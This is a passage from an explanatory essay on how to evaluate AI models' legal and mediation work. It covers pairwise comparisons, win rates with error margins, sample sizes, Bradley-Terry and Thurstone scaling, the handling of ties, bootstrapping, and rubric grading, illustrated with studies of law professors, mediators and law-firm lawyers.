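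The contracts study had real experts and many more ratings. The 16 professors made 2,918 comparisons, with a median of 200 each. Each professor preferred the models overall, at individual rates of 56% or higher. The professors were probably also co-authors, since the paper lists 16 authors from 14 law schools outside Stanford, and the participants also numbered 16 from 14 schools. Co-authorship would have given them an interest in the study, but the blinding would have made it hard to act on.

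Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors judging the answers applied a shared professional standard, because pairs of judges agreed more often than a minimum calculated from the share of judges who chose the model's answer. When two judges saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and invented facts.

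Any set of votes would pass this test. Suppose five judges compare a pair of answers and two prefer the model's. The two agree with each other, as do the other three, so four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree, or 40%. The paper's formula for minimum agreement gives |1 − 2 × 0.4|, or 20%, where 0.4 is the share of judges who prefer the model's answer. Judges who tossed coins and split the same way would exceed the minimum by the same amount. For every other split, the minimum is also no higher than the actual agreement.

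It is better to compare the agreement rates with chance. Two judges who each picked Gemini at random 76% of the time would agree on about 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). The rate for policy questions is well above that, but 65% is barely above it. The paper's better evidence for a shared standard is that judges tended to choose a professor's answer over a model's more often when other judges also rated that professor highly. The professors seem to have shared a standard, though a looser one than the paper suggests.

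In a small profession, it is hard to find evaluators who are both expert and independent. Juvekar and colleagues came close by recruiting five certified Advocates-on-Record who had written none of the answers being compared.

### What to ask the judges

Salinas and colleagues gave every judge the same audience and purpose by asking "Which response would you rather give to a student who asks the question", either in office hours or after a first-year contracts class. If the question were only "Which answer is better?", each judge would have to decide what the answer is for. They told the judges to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgment. An equivalent question for the picture dispute would be "Which message would you rather send to A and B now?"

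A professor can prefer one answer to another even when neither is acceptable, so the professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would hinder a student's learning. For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of its judges who had flagged it, and then averaged those shares to get a harm rate. The rate was 3.53% for models' answers and 12.06% for professors' answers. The second figure means that, on average, about one judge in eight flagged a professor's answer, not that one in eight of those answers was harmful.

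The flags also record quick impressions. In a trial run, each comparison took 45 seconds on average, about enough time to read two 90-word answers once. A judge working at that speed will notice a muddled explanation but may miss a subtle misstatement of a case.

Tan and colleagues first asked raters for an overall preference and a comment explaining it. Raters then compared the two messages on understanding of the dispute, neutrality, empathy and quality of resolution. The order matters because a rater who judges neutrality and empathy first is likely to base the overall preference on those judgments.

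Some questions measure how persuasive an answer is rather than how good it is. Schneiders and colleagues, for example, asked people how willing they would be to act on the advice. This is worth knowing because people may act on bad advice, but a high score does not show that the advice was right.

### Whether to allow ties

Salinas and colleagues did not allow ties. They told the professors to pick an answer even if the choice felt like a coin toss, because each vote would then carry more information and answers of equal quality would each get about half the votes. But an even split can also come from strong disagreement, as it would with the ten mediators divided over whether to state the law.

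*Thomson* let its judges record "no preference". Tan and colleagues used a five-point scale, from one side being significantly better to the other, with "about the same" in the middle. Their percentages for the messages correspond to these counts:

| What raters compared | GPT-4o better | About the same | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of intervention types | 22 | 9 | 19 |
| Intervention messages | 30 | 12 | 8 |

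A "better or equal" figure counts every tie in favor of one side, which can make that side look stronger than it is. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choice of types was better than or equal to the human choice in 62% of cases, but the human choice was also better or equal in 56%. It is fairer to count each tie as half a win, which gives GPT-4o a win rate of 53% for types and 72% for messages. Anyone who reads "better or equal" in a report should look for the number of ties.

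A forced choice is reasonable when many judges see each pair and their time is limited. With only one or two judges per pair, it is better to allow ties and ask how strong each preference is.

### Beating untrained writers

Raters in the mediation experiment showed little preference between the human and model choices of intervention types, as 22 wins against 19 across 50 disputes is too small a gap to favour either. Their preference for GPT-4o's messages was much clearer, and their comments help explain why. They found its messages smoother and clearer, and its tone suited to mediation. The human writers more often misunderstood the dispute or what the parties wanted. They also tended to propose very specific solutions or say who was at fault, which a mediator should generally avoid.

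Several of these weaknesses probably come from the choice of baseline. Native speakers would have written more smoothly, and training in mediation teaches people not to assign blame. The experiment supports the conclusion that raters without mediation training preferred messages from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to those of writers who also had no such training. It does not show that GPT-4o could match a trained mediator, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

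That finding is still useful because many disputes are worth less than a mediator would cost, so the realistic alternative to a model may be an untrained volunteer or nobody at all. Untrained writers are a sensible baseline for a service that handles such disputes, but not for one that is considering replacing its professional mediators.

Raters usually preferred GPT-4o's messages to the human ones, which also supports the decision not to treat the human messages as a gold standard. Tan and colleagues suggest that the survey approach of Ma and her co-authors may suit such work better. They also found no hallucinations or other obvious defects in GPT-4o's messages. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, and it left the raters with little basis for judgment except preference.

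### Beating experts in a hurry

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.75%. Salinas and colleagues also used a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns pairwise results into one score per competitor. It ranked Gemini first, one of the professors second and NotebookLM third. The study never compared two professors' answers with each other, so the professors' ranking relative to one another depends entirely on how each did against the models. Individual professors' harm rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one professor did better on this measure than either model.

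The professors are real experts, so this result is much more impressive than the one from the mediation experiment. It supports the conclusion that in August 2025 they would usually rather have given a student a model's short answer than one a colleague had written in about three minutes. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed answers whose writers had said they did not teach the subject or had needed to look something up, so unfamiliar questions do not explain the preference.

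The study is much weaker evidence of what professors can do with more time. It also leaves out the conversation that makes office hours useful, in which a professor can ask what the student has misunderstood. And a preferred answer may not teach the student more. The headline of Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* is therefore too broad. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, is more careful in the same article, saying it is still an open question how to use such tools to improve learning.

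### Losing to the best candidate

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat most of the contracts professors, was also the strongest of the three models in the Indian exam study, and there it lost. Juvekar and colleagues compared it with the script of the top scorer in the 2023 exam. All five graders gave the human script a higher total. Their average marks were:

| Exam paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate |
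|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 |

The paper describes the result on leading cases as a statistical tie, but only one of the five graders gave the two scripts equal marks. The other four put the human ahead by 12 to 18 points. The comparison also leaves out the exam's fourth paper, on drafting. A grader had found a trial draft by Gemini "not evaluable" because it broke so many of the court's formal rules. Including the drafting paper would probably have widened the gap.

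The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differed in several ways, any of which could have changed the winner. The professors compared answers of about 90 words and chose the one they would rather give a student. The advocates marked whole exam papers against a rubric that rewarded correct citations and proper procedure, and the human paper was the best of its year.

Losing to the top candidate also doesn't show that Gemini was worse than an ordinary Advocate-on-Record. To judge whether language models are ready for court, the question in the study's title, a script that only just passed would have been a more useful baseline, since the Supreme Court lets its author practise too. Evaluators with the budget should include both a typical practitioner and an excellent one, so that they can distinguish a model that falls between the two from one that loses to both.

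## Turning pairwise choices into scores with error margins

In the mediation experiment by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o's choice of intervention types had 22 wins, 9 ties and 19 losses against the human choice, a win rate of 53%. Another 50 disputes would have given a somewhat different figure, so a win rate needs an error margin. The usual one is a *95% interval*, which comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. To calculate it, the evaluator scores each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0:

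1. The average score is (22 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.53, which is the win rate.
2. The average squared score is (22 × 1 + 9 × 0.25) / 50 = 0.485.
3. The variance is 0.485 − 0.53² = 0.204.
4. The standard error is √(0.204 / 50) = 0.064.
5. The interval is 0.53 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or roughly 40% to 66%.

This interval includes 50%, so the experiment doesn't show whose choice of types was better. For the messages, the average score is (30 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 50, or 0.72. The variance is 0.66 − 0.72² = 0.142, the standard error is 0.053, and the interval is roughly 62% to 82%, so raters clearly preferred GPT-4o's messages. The "better or equal" figures don't show this difference, because GPT-4o's is well above 50% for both types and messages.

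| Measure | Intervention types | Intervention messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o "better or equal" | 62% | 84% |
| Human "better or equal" | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-4o's win rate, ties as half | 53% | 72% |
| 95% interval | 40% to 66% | 62% to 82% |
| GPT-4o's win rate, ties dropped | 54% | 79% |

A win rate also doesn't show how strongly raters felt. On intervention types, raters called GPT-4o's choice significantly better 11 times and the human choice significantly better 5 times. Among slight preferences, the human choice led 14 to 11. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but an evaluator who collects the strength of preferences should publish it.

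### How many comparisons are enough

Small differences take a surprising number of judgments to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of decisive judgments, meaning those that are not ties:

number needed ≈ 2.63 / (true win rate − 0.5)²

With that many judgments, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, 1.28 to the 90% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the difference quadruples the work:

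| True win rate | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 53% | about 2,900 |

GPT-4o won 30 of the 38 decisive verdicts on messages. If that was its true win rate, 32 decisive verdicts would have been enough to detect a difference from an even split. It won 22 of the 41 decisive verdicts on intervention types, and detecting a difference that small would take almost 2,000.

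Finding no significant difference between two models therefore doesn't show that they are equally good. Lee argues that inconclusive comparisons often just had too few judgments. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 judgments had win rates within ten percentage points of 50%.

Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive judgments and putting the resulting win rate into the formula, but a pilot that small is unreliable. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, which means 731 decisive judgments are needed. The 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be as low as 66 or far above 731. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter. A legal aid office that would change its practice only for a win rate of 60%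 or more can plan for about 263 decisive judgments.

### Thurstone's scale

When there are more than two competitors, a win rate depends on the opponents, so the evaluator needs a common scale. A model that wins 60% of the time against experienced mediators may well be better than one that wins 70% against law students.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to turn pairwise choices into scores. Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may choose differently. He treated the perceived quality of each sample as fluctuating around a typical value, with the person choosing whichever sample seems better at that moment. These fluctuations reverse the choice more often when the samples are closer in quality, so the share of comparisons each sample wins gives the distance between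 them.

In the simplest version, every sample's perceived quality fluctuates independently and by the same amount. The distance is then 1.414 × *z*, where *z* is the standard normal value with the winning share of the distribution below it. If a sample wins 70% of the time, *z* is 0.52, so the distance is 0.74 standard deviations of the fluctuation.

This calculation does not need a correct answer, so it suits non-verifiable tasks. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that the proportions count similar judgments, not correct ones. The scale measures quality as the raters perceive it, and if they share a mistaken preference, the scale reflects it.

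### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way, but replaces the normal curve with one that is easier to calculate:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(A's score − B's score))

Here *e* is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Ernst Zermelo proposed the model for chess in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982) reports in *Paired Comparisons* that this model and Thurstone's version give very similar results in practice.

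Suppose lawyers compare three drafts of a client letter, with 20 comparisons for each pair and no ties:

| Pair | Result | Actual win rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 14 to 6 | 70% | 69% |
| B against C | 13 to 7 | 65% | 65% |
| A against C | 16 to 4 | 80% | 81% |

The predictions come from scores of 1.42 for A, 0.60 for B and 0 for C. To find these scores, a program starts by giving every draft a strength of 1. With equal strengths, each draft should win 20 of its 40 comparisons, but A won 30, B won 19 and C won 11. The program multiplies each draft's strength by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins, which gives 1.5, 0.95 and 0.55. With these new strengths, it predicts 26.9 wins for A, 20.4 for B and 12.7 for C. These predictions are closer but still wrong, so the program repeats the step until the predicted and actual wins match. The scores are the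 natural logarithms of the final strengths.

This is Zermelo's method. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes a variant that reaches the same scores, sometimes more than a hundred times faster. For three drafts, either method takes a fraction of a second.

Only the differences between scores matter, so the evaluator can set any one score to zero, as with C here. Some evaluators rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a test of how well models read complex documents, multiplies them by about 174, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French users' votes on chatbots, sets the average rating at 1,000. Multiplying by 174 turns A's lead over B into about 142 points, but A still wins 69% of the time.

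The model can also compare drafts that nobody has compared directly. If the lawyers had never seen A beside C, it could still estimate the gap from how each did against B. This saves expensive expert time, but it works only if a chain of comparisons links all the drafts. With only two competitors, as in the mediation experiment, the model gives no information beyond the win rate.

If a draft wins every comparison, the program keeps raising its score without limit, because no finite score corresponds to a 100% win rate. This happens easily in small legal evaluations. Newman's solution is to start with a mild assumption about the scores, which has the same effect as giving every draft one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

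Pooling many judgments can produce a good ranking from mediocre individual choices. Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare answers designed to be excellent, good or intermediate. A single judgment favoured the better answer only 66.9% of the time, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each task produced rankings whose average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908. Each task had about 17 judgments per pair of quality levels. If 17 independent lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The 0.908 measures the pooled rankings, so it doesn't show that one lawyer's choice is nearly as reliable.

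### What to do with ties

Analysts using a Bradley-Terry model commonly drop ties, count them as half a win for each side, or add a term for how often ties happen. The choice depends on the purpose. Bradley notes that dropping ties gives the most powerful test of whether any difference exists, but that someone estimating market share has to treat them differently. A mediation service that wants to know how often a model's message would be an improvement also needs to keep the ties, because switching to the model would gain nothing in those disputes.

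One well-known extension, which Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, makes ties most likely between competitors of equal strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against this assumption from three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. Users were almost no more likely to call a tie when the two models had similar ratings. Ties depended more on the question, and were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Leaving ties out of the rating updates also improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by a relative 1% to 3% or so.

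Those votes came from the general public, so lawyers may use ties differently. Still, many ties in a legal evaluation may mean that the tasks were too easy to separate the competitors. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of creative ideas, sensibly leaves ties out of the Bradley-Terry fit but reports the number of ties and a win rate that counts each tie as half a win.

### Cycles and divided raters

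A single score per competitor cannot represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Cycles can appear even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one lawyer cares most about accuracy and ranks the drafts A, B, C. A second cares most about brevity and ranks them B, C, A, while a third cares most about tone and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

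Besides forbidding cycles, the model requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). In the example with 20 comparisons per pair, A beat C 80% of the time and the other two rates were 70% and 65%, so the data satisfy this condition.

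Bradley describes a test of whether the model fits. For each competitor in each pair, the evaluator calculates (actual wins − predicted wins)² / predicted wins, then adds up the results. With three competitors, a total above 3.84 is evidence against the model at the 5% level. For *t* competitors, the threshold comes from a chi-square distribution with (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)/2 degrees of freedom.

The predicted wins in the example are 13.9 for A over B, 12.9 for B over C and 16.1 for A over C. The total is about 0.01, so the model fits very well. If the drafts instead formed a perfect cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by 14 to 6, all three would have 20 wins and get equal scores. The model would then predict 10 to 10 for every pair. The total would be 9.6, and the test would detect the problem. If each result in the cycle were 12 to 8, the total would be only 2.4 and the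 test would miss it.

Passing the test in a small study is therefore weak reassurance, and evaluators should publish the win rate for every pair alongside the scores. If the model fails the test, they should look for the pairs that caused the failure. Bradley found that the model usually fitted consumer tests well, and that when it didn't, one product often had a feature the others lacked. In a legal test, this could be the only draft that attaches a marked-up contract. If the cycle is real, the table of win rates summarises the results better than any ranking. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) also describes a version of the model that does not require a consistent order.

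The scores can also hide a split between raters. In an example from Bradley, two people tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times:

| Diet | Taster 1's wins | Taster 2's wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The totals show no significant difference between the diets, but Taster 1 strongly disliked the first diet, which was Taster 2's favourite. Bradley's test for disagreement compares how well the model fits when the tasters share one set of scores with how well it fits when each has their own. Separate scores improve the fit by about 8.5, well above the threshold of 5.99, so the tasters really did disagree. An evaluator could use the same test to compare mediators who think a mediator may state the law with those who think it is forbidden.

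### Why intervals must resample raters and tasks

The interval of 40% to 66% for the mediation experiment assumes 50 independent verdicts. They were probably not independent, because a small group wrote the human answers and a small group rated them. If one evaluator dislikes GPT-4o's style, that affects their verdict on every dispute they rated. Verdicts on the same task are also related, since one unusually bad answer will produce a run of similar verdicts.

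A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If each rater makes *m* judgments, and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

effective number of judgments = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose 20 lawyers make 10 comparisons each and a model wins 60% of the 200. Treating the judgments as independent gives an interval of 53% to 67%, which looks like a clear win. If judgments by the same lawyer have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 are equivalent to only about 71 independent judgments. The interval then widens to 49% to 71%, which includes 50%, so the win is no longer clear.

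The usual remedy is the *bootstrap*, in which a program repeatedly draws random samples from the study's own data, recalculates the scores each time and measures how much they vary. It has to draw related judgments together, as whole groups. Yang and colleagues drew lawyers at random, allowing repeats, then drew from each lawyer's completed tasks in the same way, keeping the three judgments on each task together. They did this 2,000 times.

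That procedure accounts for lawyers' habits, but because it draws tasks separately for each lawyer, it may miss a peculiarity of a task that affected everyone who judged it. For error margins that apply to new lawyers and new tasks, the program can draw lawyers and tasks independently. If it draws one lawyer twice and one task three times, that lawyer's judgments on that task count six times.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of models' research ideas, covered 200 topics, each with four proposals and therefore six pairs. Drawing whole topics instead of single pairs, which keeps related judgments together, made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 draws. *What Wins a Vote?* drew individual votes for its main intervals, so they may be too narrow if some users voted many times.

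Bootstrapping can't make up for having very few raters. Three lawyers who make 500 judgments each still represent three lawyers' tastes, so with a fixed budget it is usually better to recruit more lawyers and have each make fewer judgments. The bootstrap also can't detect a bias that all the raters share. *AmbiHTMLBench* warns that a model's first place in every resample describes the resampling results and does not make it certain that the model is best.

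### When every answer is inadequate

Suppose all three drafts of the client letter give the wrong filing deadline. The lawyers could still prefer A to B and B to C, and A would still score 1.42. Correcting the deadline in all three might not change the scores. Similarly, the winning message in the picture dispute may have been one that no trained mediator would send.

Scores from separate studies aren't comparable either. An answer that scores 1.42 above a terrible draft may be worse than one that scores 0.2 above a good draft.

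An evaluator can deal with both problems by adding an anchor, which is an answer that a panel of experts has separately judged to be barely acceptable. Raters compare it with the other answers without knowing which one it is. If the anchor scored 1.80 in the example, the model would predict that the best draft, A, loses to it 59% of the time. A would still rank first among the three drafts, but the law firm should not send any of them.

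## Choosing between pairwise comparison and rubrics

Pairwise comparison can show that lawyers prefer draft A to draft B, but not what B's author should fix. A rubric can show what to fix because raters mark each part of the draft separately. However, rubrics take a lot of expert time to write, and when one group of lawyers used both methods on the same tasks, the rubrics were much worse at ranking the answers.

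### Building and scoring a rubric

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics for 850 tasks from Chinese legal practice, with about 12,500 criteria in total. Legal experts first decided what good work looks like for each type of task, then wrote criteria for each case. In a consultation, for example, the client leaves out important facts, and each criterion names one that the model has to ask about. In a case analysis, the criteria cover the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes, and reasoning has the most weight.

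One case concerns a couple who divorced on paper to qualify for buying a home, went on living together, and then disagreed over lottery winnings. A model's answer scored as follows:

| Part of the answer | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 | 10 |
| Facts | 20 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 30 | 24 |
| Statutes | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 49 |

The answer correctly concluded that the couple owned the winnings jointly, but it left out why they had divorced and didn't cite the article on dividing joint property. A judge without the rubric gave it 76.5 points. Shi and colleagues chose this example to make their case, so it shows what a rubric can catch but not how often it does.

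A rubric can also subtract points for each error. For the email about what a client may not do between signing a deal and closing it, the rubric could give three points for listing the forbidden actions, three for explaining how to get the other side's consent and two for a clear layout. It could then subtract two points for every clause the email cites that isn't in the agreement. An email that earns all eight points but cites two such clauses would score 4.

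When rubric points are added up, an answer's strengths can outweigh a fatal mistake. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge had the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the human exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends deciding in advance which errors should fail an answer, though the study did not test whether such a rule would have caught the errors in these judgments.

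The rubric's author also has to decide how to treat errors that follow from earlier ones. If a letter gets the date of a breach wrong and then correctly calculates a deadline from that date, the deadline will be wrong too. German examination law forbids penalising the same error twice, so a student would lose marks only for the date. But a client who relied on the letter would still miss the deadline, so an evaluator of client letters could reasonably fail a letter for a wrong deadline, whatever caused it.

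Expert rubrics take time to write. Each PLawBench task took an average of three expert hours, or about 2,550 hours for the whole set. Having a model draft the rubrics would save time, but Nagl reports that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones. Rubrics do make human graders more consistent. In a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, grades for the same script were 2.94 points apart with a marking scheme and 5.25 points apart without one.

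### Both methods on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two methods in law. They took 30 tasks and their rubrics from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. The rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria, some of which subtracted points. The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert data.

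The researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew without using either method, so they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write all of them. The prompt set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance all at the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level.

For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level. The lawyer either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed, and then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices. To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues checked how often each favoured the answer with the higher intended quality, counting equal rubric scores as half:

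| Measure | Pairwise | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median minutes per judgment | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The success rates of single judgments differed by 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

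Pairwise comparison saves time only when there are few answers to compare. Three answers make three pairs, so both methods needed three judgments per task. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and at these speeds, comparing them all would take about 86 minutes, against 47 minutes for scoring the ten answers with a rubric. The two methods take about the same time for six answers. An evaluator can skip some pairs, but large sets are still slow. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, cite a study in which five science teachers spent 14 hours comparing 154 short answers, while ordinary marking took three hours.

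### How modest judgments produce a good ranking

Chance errors largely cancel out when many lawyers judge the same pair. At the pairwise success rate of 66.9%, a majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right about 93% of the time, but at the rubrics' 54.2% it would be right only about 64% of the time. This is close to what happened across the three pairs of levels, where the pooled pairwise choices gave the intended order 91% of the time and the pooled rubric scores 57%. Pooling therefore widened the gap between the two methods from about 13 percentage points to 34.

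Pooling, like averaging grades, can't correct mistakes that most lawyers share, and rubrics add a source of shared mistakes because every lawyer uses the same criteria. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 300 lawyers to raise accuracy from 54.2% to 93% by majority vote. Even then, the majority would be wrong on any task where the rubric scored the worse answer higher.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

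Yang and colleagues compared scores on each criterion and found that about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the better answer earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time, the same 75.4% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. A criterion such as "states the filing deadline" can't separate two letters that both state it, even if only one explains what to do when the client has missed it. Since the same capable model wrote every answer from the same documents, most answers probably covered the same basic points.

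When the researchers removed deductions, the number of tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" rose only from 17 to 19, so deductions were not the main problem for the lawyers.

They mattered much more when a model did the scoring. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose average scores were:

| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
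| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more to deductions, so the "excellent" ones had the lowest total. GPT-5.4 scored the "excellent" answer above the "intermediate" one on only 11 of 30 tasks, but on 25 when deductions were removed. The better answers may have contained more errors, or their greater length may have given GPT-5.4 more to deduct points for. Evaluators should publish points earned and points deducted separately, because the total alone can hide that the better answers earned more.

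All eight models that Yang and colleagues tried recovered the intended order better with pairwise comparison than with rubrics:

| Rater | Pairwise | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than the lawyers at pairwise comparison, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work. The answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a program that always picked the answer with more words would have beaten every rater in the table.

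### How far to trust the result

That link with length is the most serious problem with the study. When Yang and colleagues later reversed which answer was longer, the lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answers disappeared. Some of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison may therefore come from a preference for length. That preference isn't necessarily wrong, since longer answers may contain more useful analysis.

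The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because asking a model for an excellent answer doesn't guarantee one. The team had a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience review its approach and had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 comparisons, so some "good" answers may have been better. Because this check was pairwise, the researchers had evidence before the lawyers started that pairwise comparison could detect the levels, but they report no similar check with the rubrics.

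The most experienced lawyers were the least likely to agree with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the answer intended to be better in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. The first group had only seven lawyers and the second had three, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers have a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt.

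Real drafts also tend to be strong in some ways and weak in others, whereas the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. In a follow-up using answers that mixed strengths and weaknesses, GPT-5.4 favoured the better answer 58% of the time when comparing pairs and 45% of the time when scoring with rubrics. This gap was similar to the earlier one, but no lawyers took part in the follow-up.

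Finally, the rubrics may not have measured the differences between the answers well. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of them concerned one of the six qualities. But most of those were about completeness, so a draft with better judgment or more nuance could earn few extra points. Nagl also objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics measure well.

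The result is therefore strong evidence that these rubrics were bad at ranking these answers, but weaker evidence about rubrics in general, especially ones that experts design and test for the differences they need to measure.

### Law exams favour the rubric

Rubrics did much better in *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), in which language models regraded exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. The study covered 205 student scripts, according to Nagl. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only an open prompt. Having GPT-5 compare scripts in pairs using the rubric brought no further improvement.

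The difference from the law-firm study is probably largely due to the answers being evaluated. Some students spot an issue that others miss, so a criterion for that issue distinguishes their answers. Claude's answers more often covered the same points but differed in how well they handled them.

The measures of success also differed. Cope and colleagues measured agreement with the professor's own grades, which favors any method that uses the professor's rubric. Eric Posner, a co-author, says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades". According to the article, a more structured rubric brings the model closer to one professor's approach but leaves less room to reward an unexpected answer. A correlation of 0.93 may therefore partly reflect how well the rubric conveyed that professor's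 preferences.

The exam study also doesn't show what human graders would do, or how well pairwise comparison would work without a rubric, since GPT-5 had one in both conditions.

Egelandsdal and Færstad had nine human examiners compare 107 papers from two Norwegian law courses in pairs, without requiring them to follow a rubric. Each paper was compared about 15 times. The rankings were reliable, scoring 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. After course coordinators converted the rankings into grades, more than 90% of the papers were within one grade of their original grade, but fewer than half matched it exactly. A single examiner had usually given the original grade, so a mismatch doesn't show which grade was wrong.

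To turn the rankings into grades, the coordinators had to look for gaps in the ranking and reread the papers on either side of each possible boundary. They would still have had no individual explanation to give a student who asked why a paper got a C.

### Reasons that people can check and contest

Nagl's main argument for rubrics is that pairwise comparison doesn't give reasons for a grade. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for theirs. A pairwise result shows only that one script is better than another, and a script's place in the ranking can change when the other scripts change. With a rubric, a candidate can see the standard and dispute how the examiner applied it to a particular passage.

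The same applies when a law firm rejects an AI product and the supplier asks why. If the firm says only that the product lost 61% of its comparisons, the supplier has nothing specific to answer. But if the firm says the product failed to mention a consent requirement in 12 of 30 emails, the supplier can check those emails and may find that two did mention it.

Raters can also explain their pairwise choices, as they did in the mediation experiment by Tan and colleagues. But they explain them after choosing, and each rater may have applied a different standard. Rubrics have a similar problem, because a rater who likes a draft overall may be generous on every criterion. Nagl suggests requiring a quotation from the answer for each point awarded, but a quotation shows only that the passage exists, and someone still has to judge whether it deserves the point.

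One objection to Nagl is that a rubric can be completely transparent and still miss most of what makes one answer better than another, as the law-firm study shows. But transparency made that failure easier to investigate. Yang and colleagues could find the ties only because the lawyers had scored each criterion separately. A bad set of pairwise choices would have given them far fewer clues.

Nagl develops rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may bias the case for rubrics. That case is still convincing when somebody has to defend a result to the person it affects, but it matters less when a firm only wants to know which of two systems its lawyers prefer.

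### Which method to use
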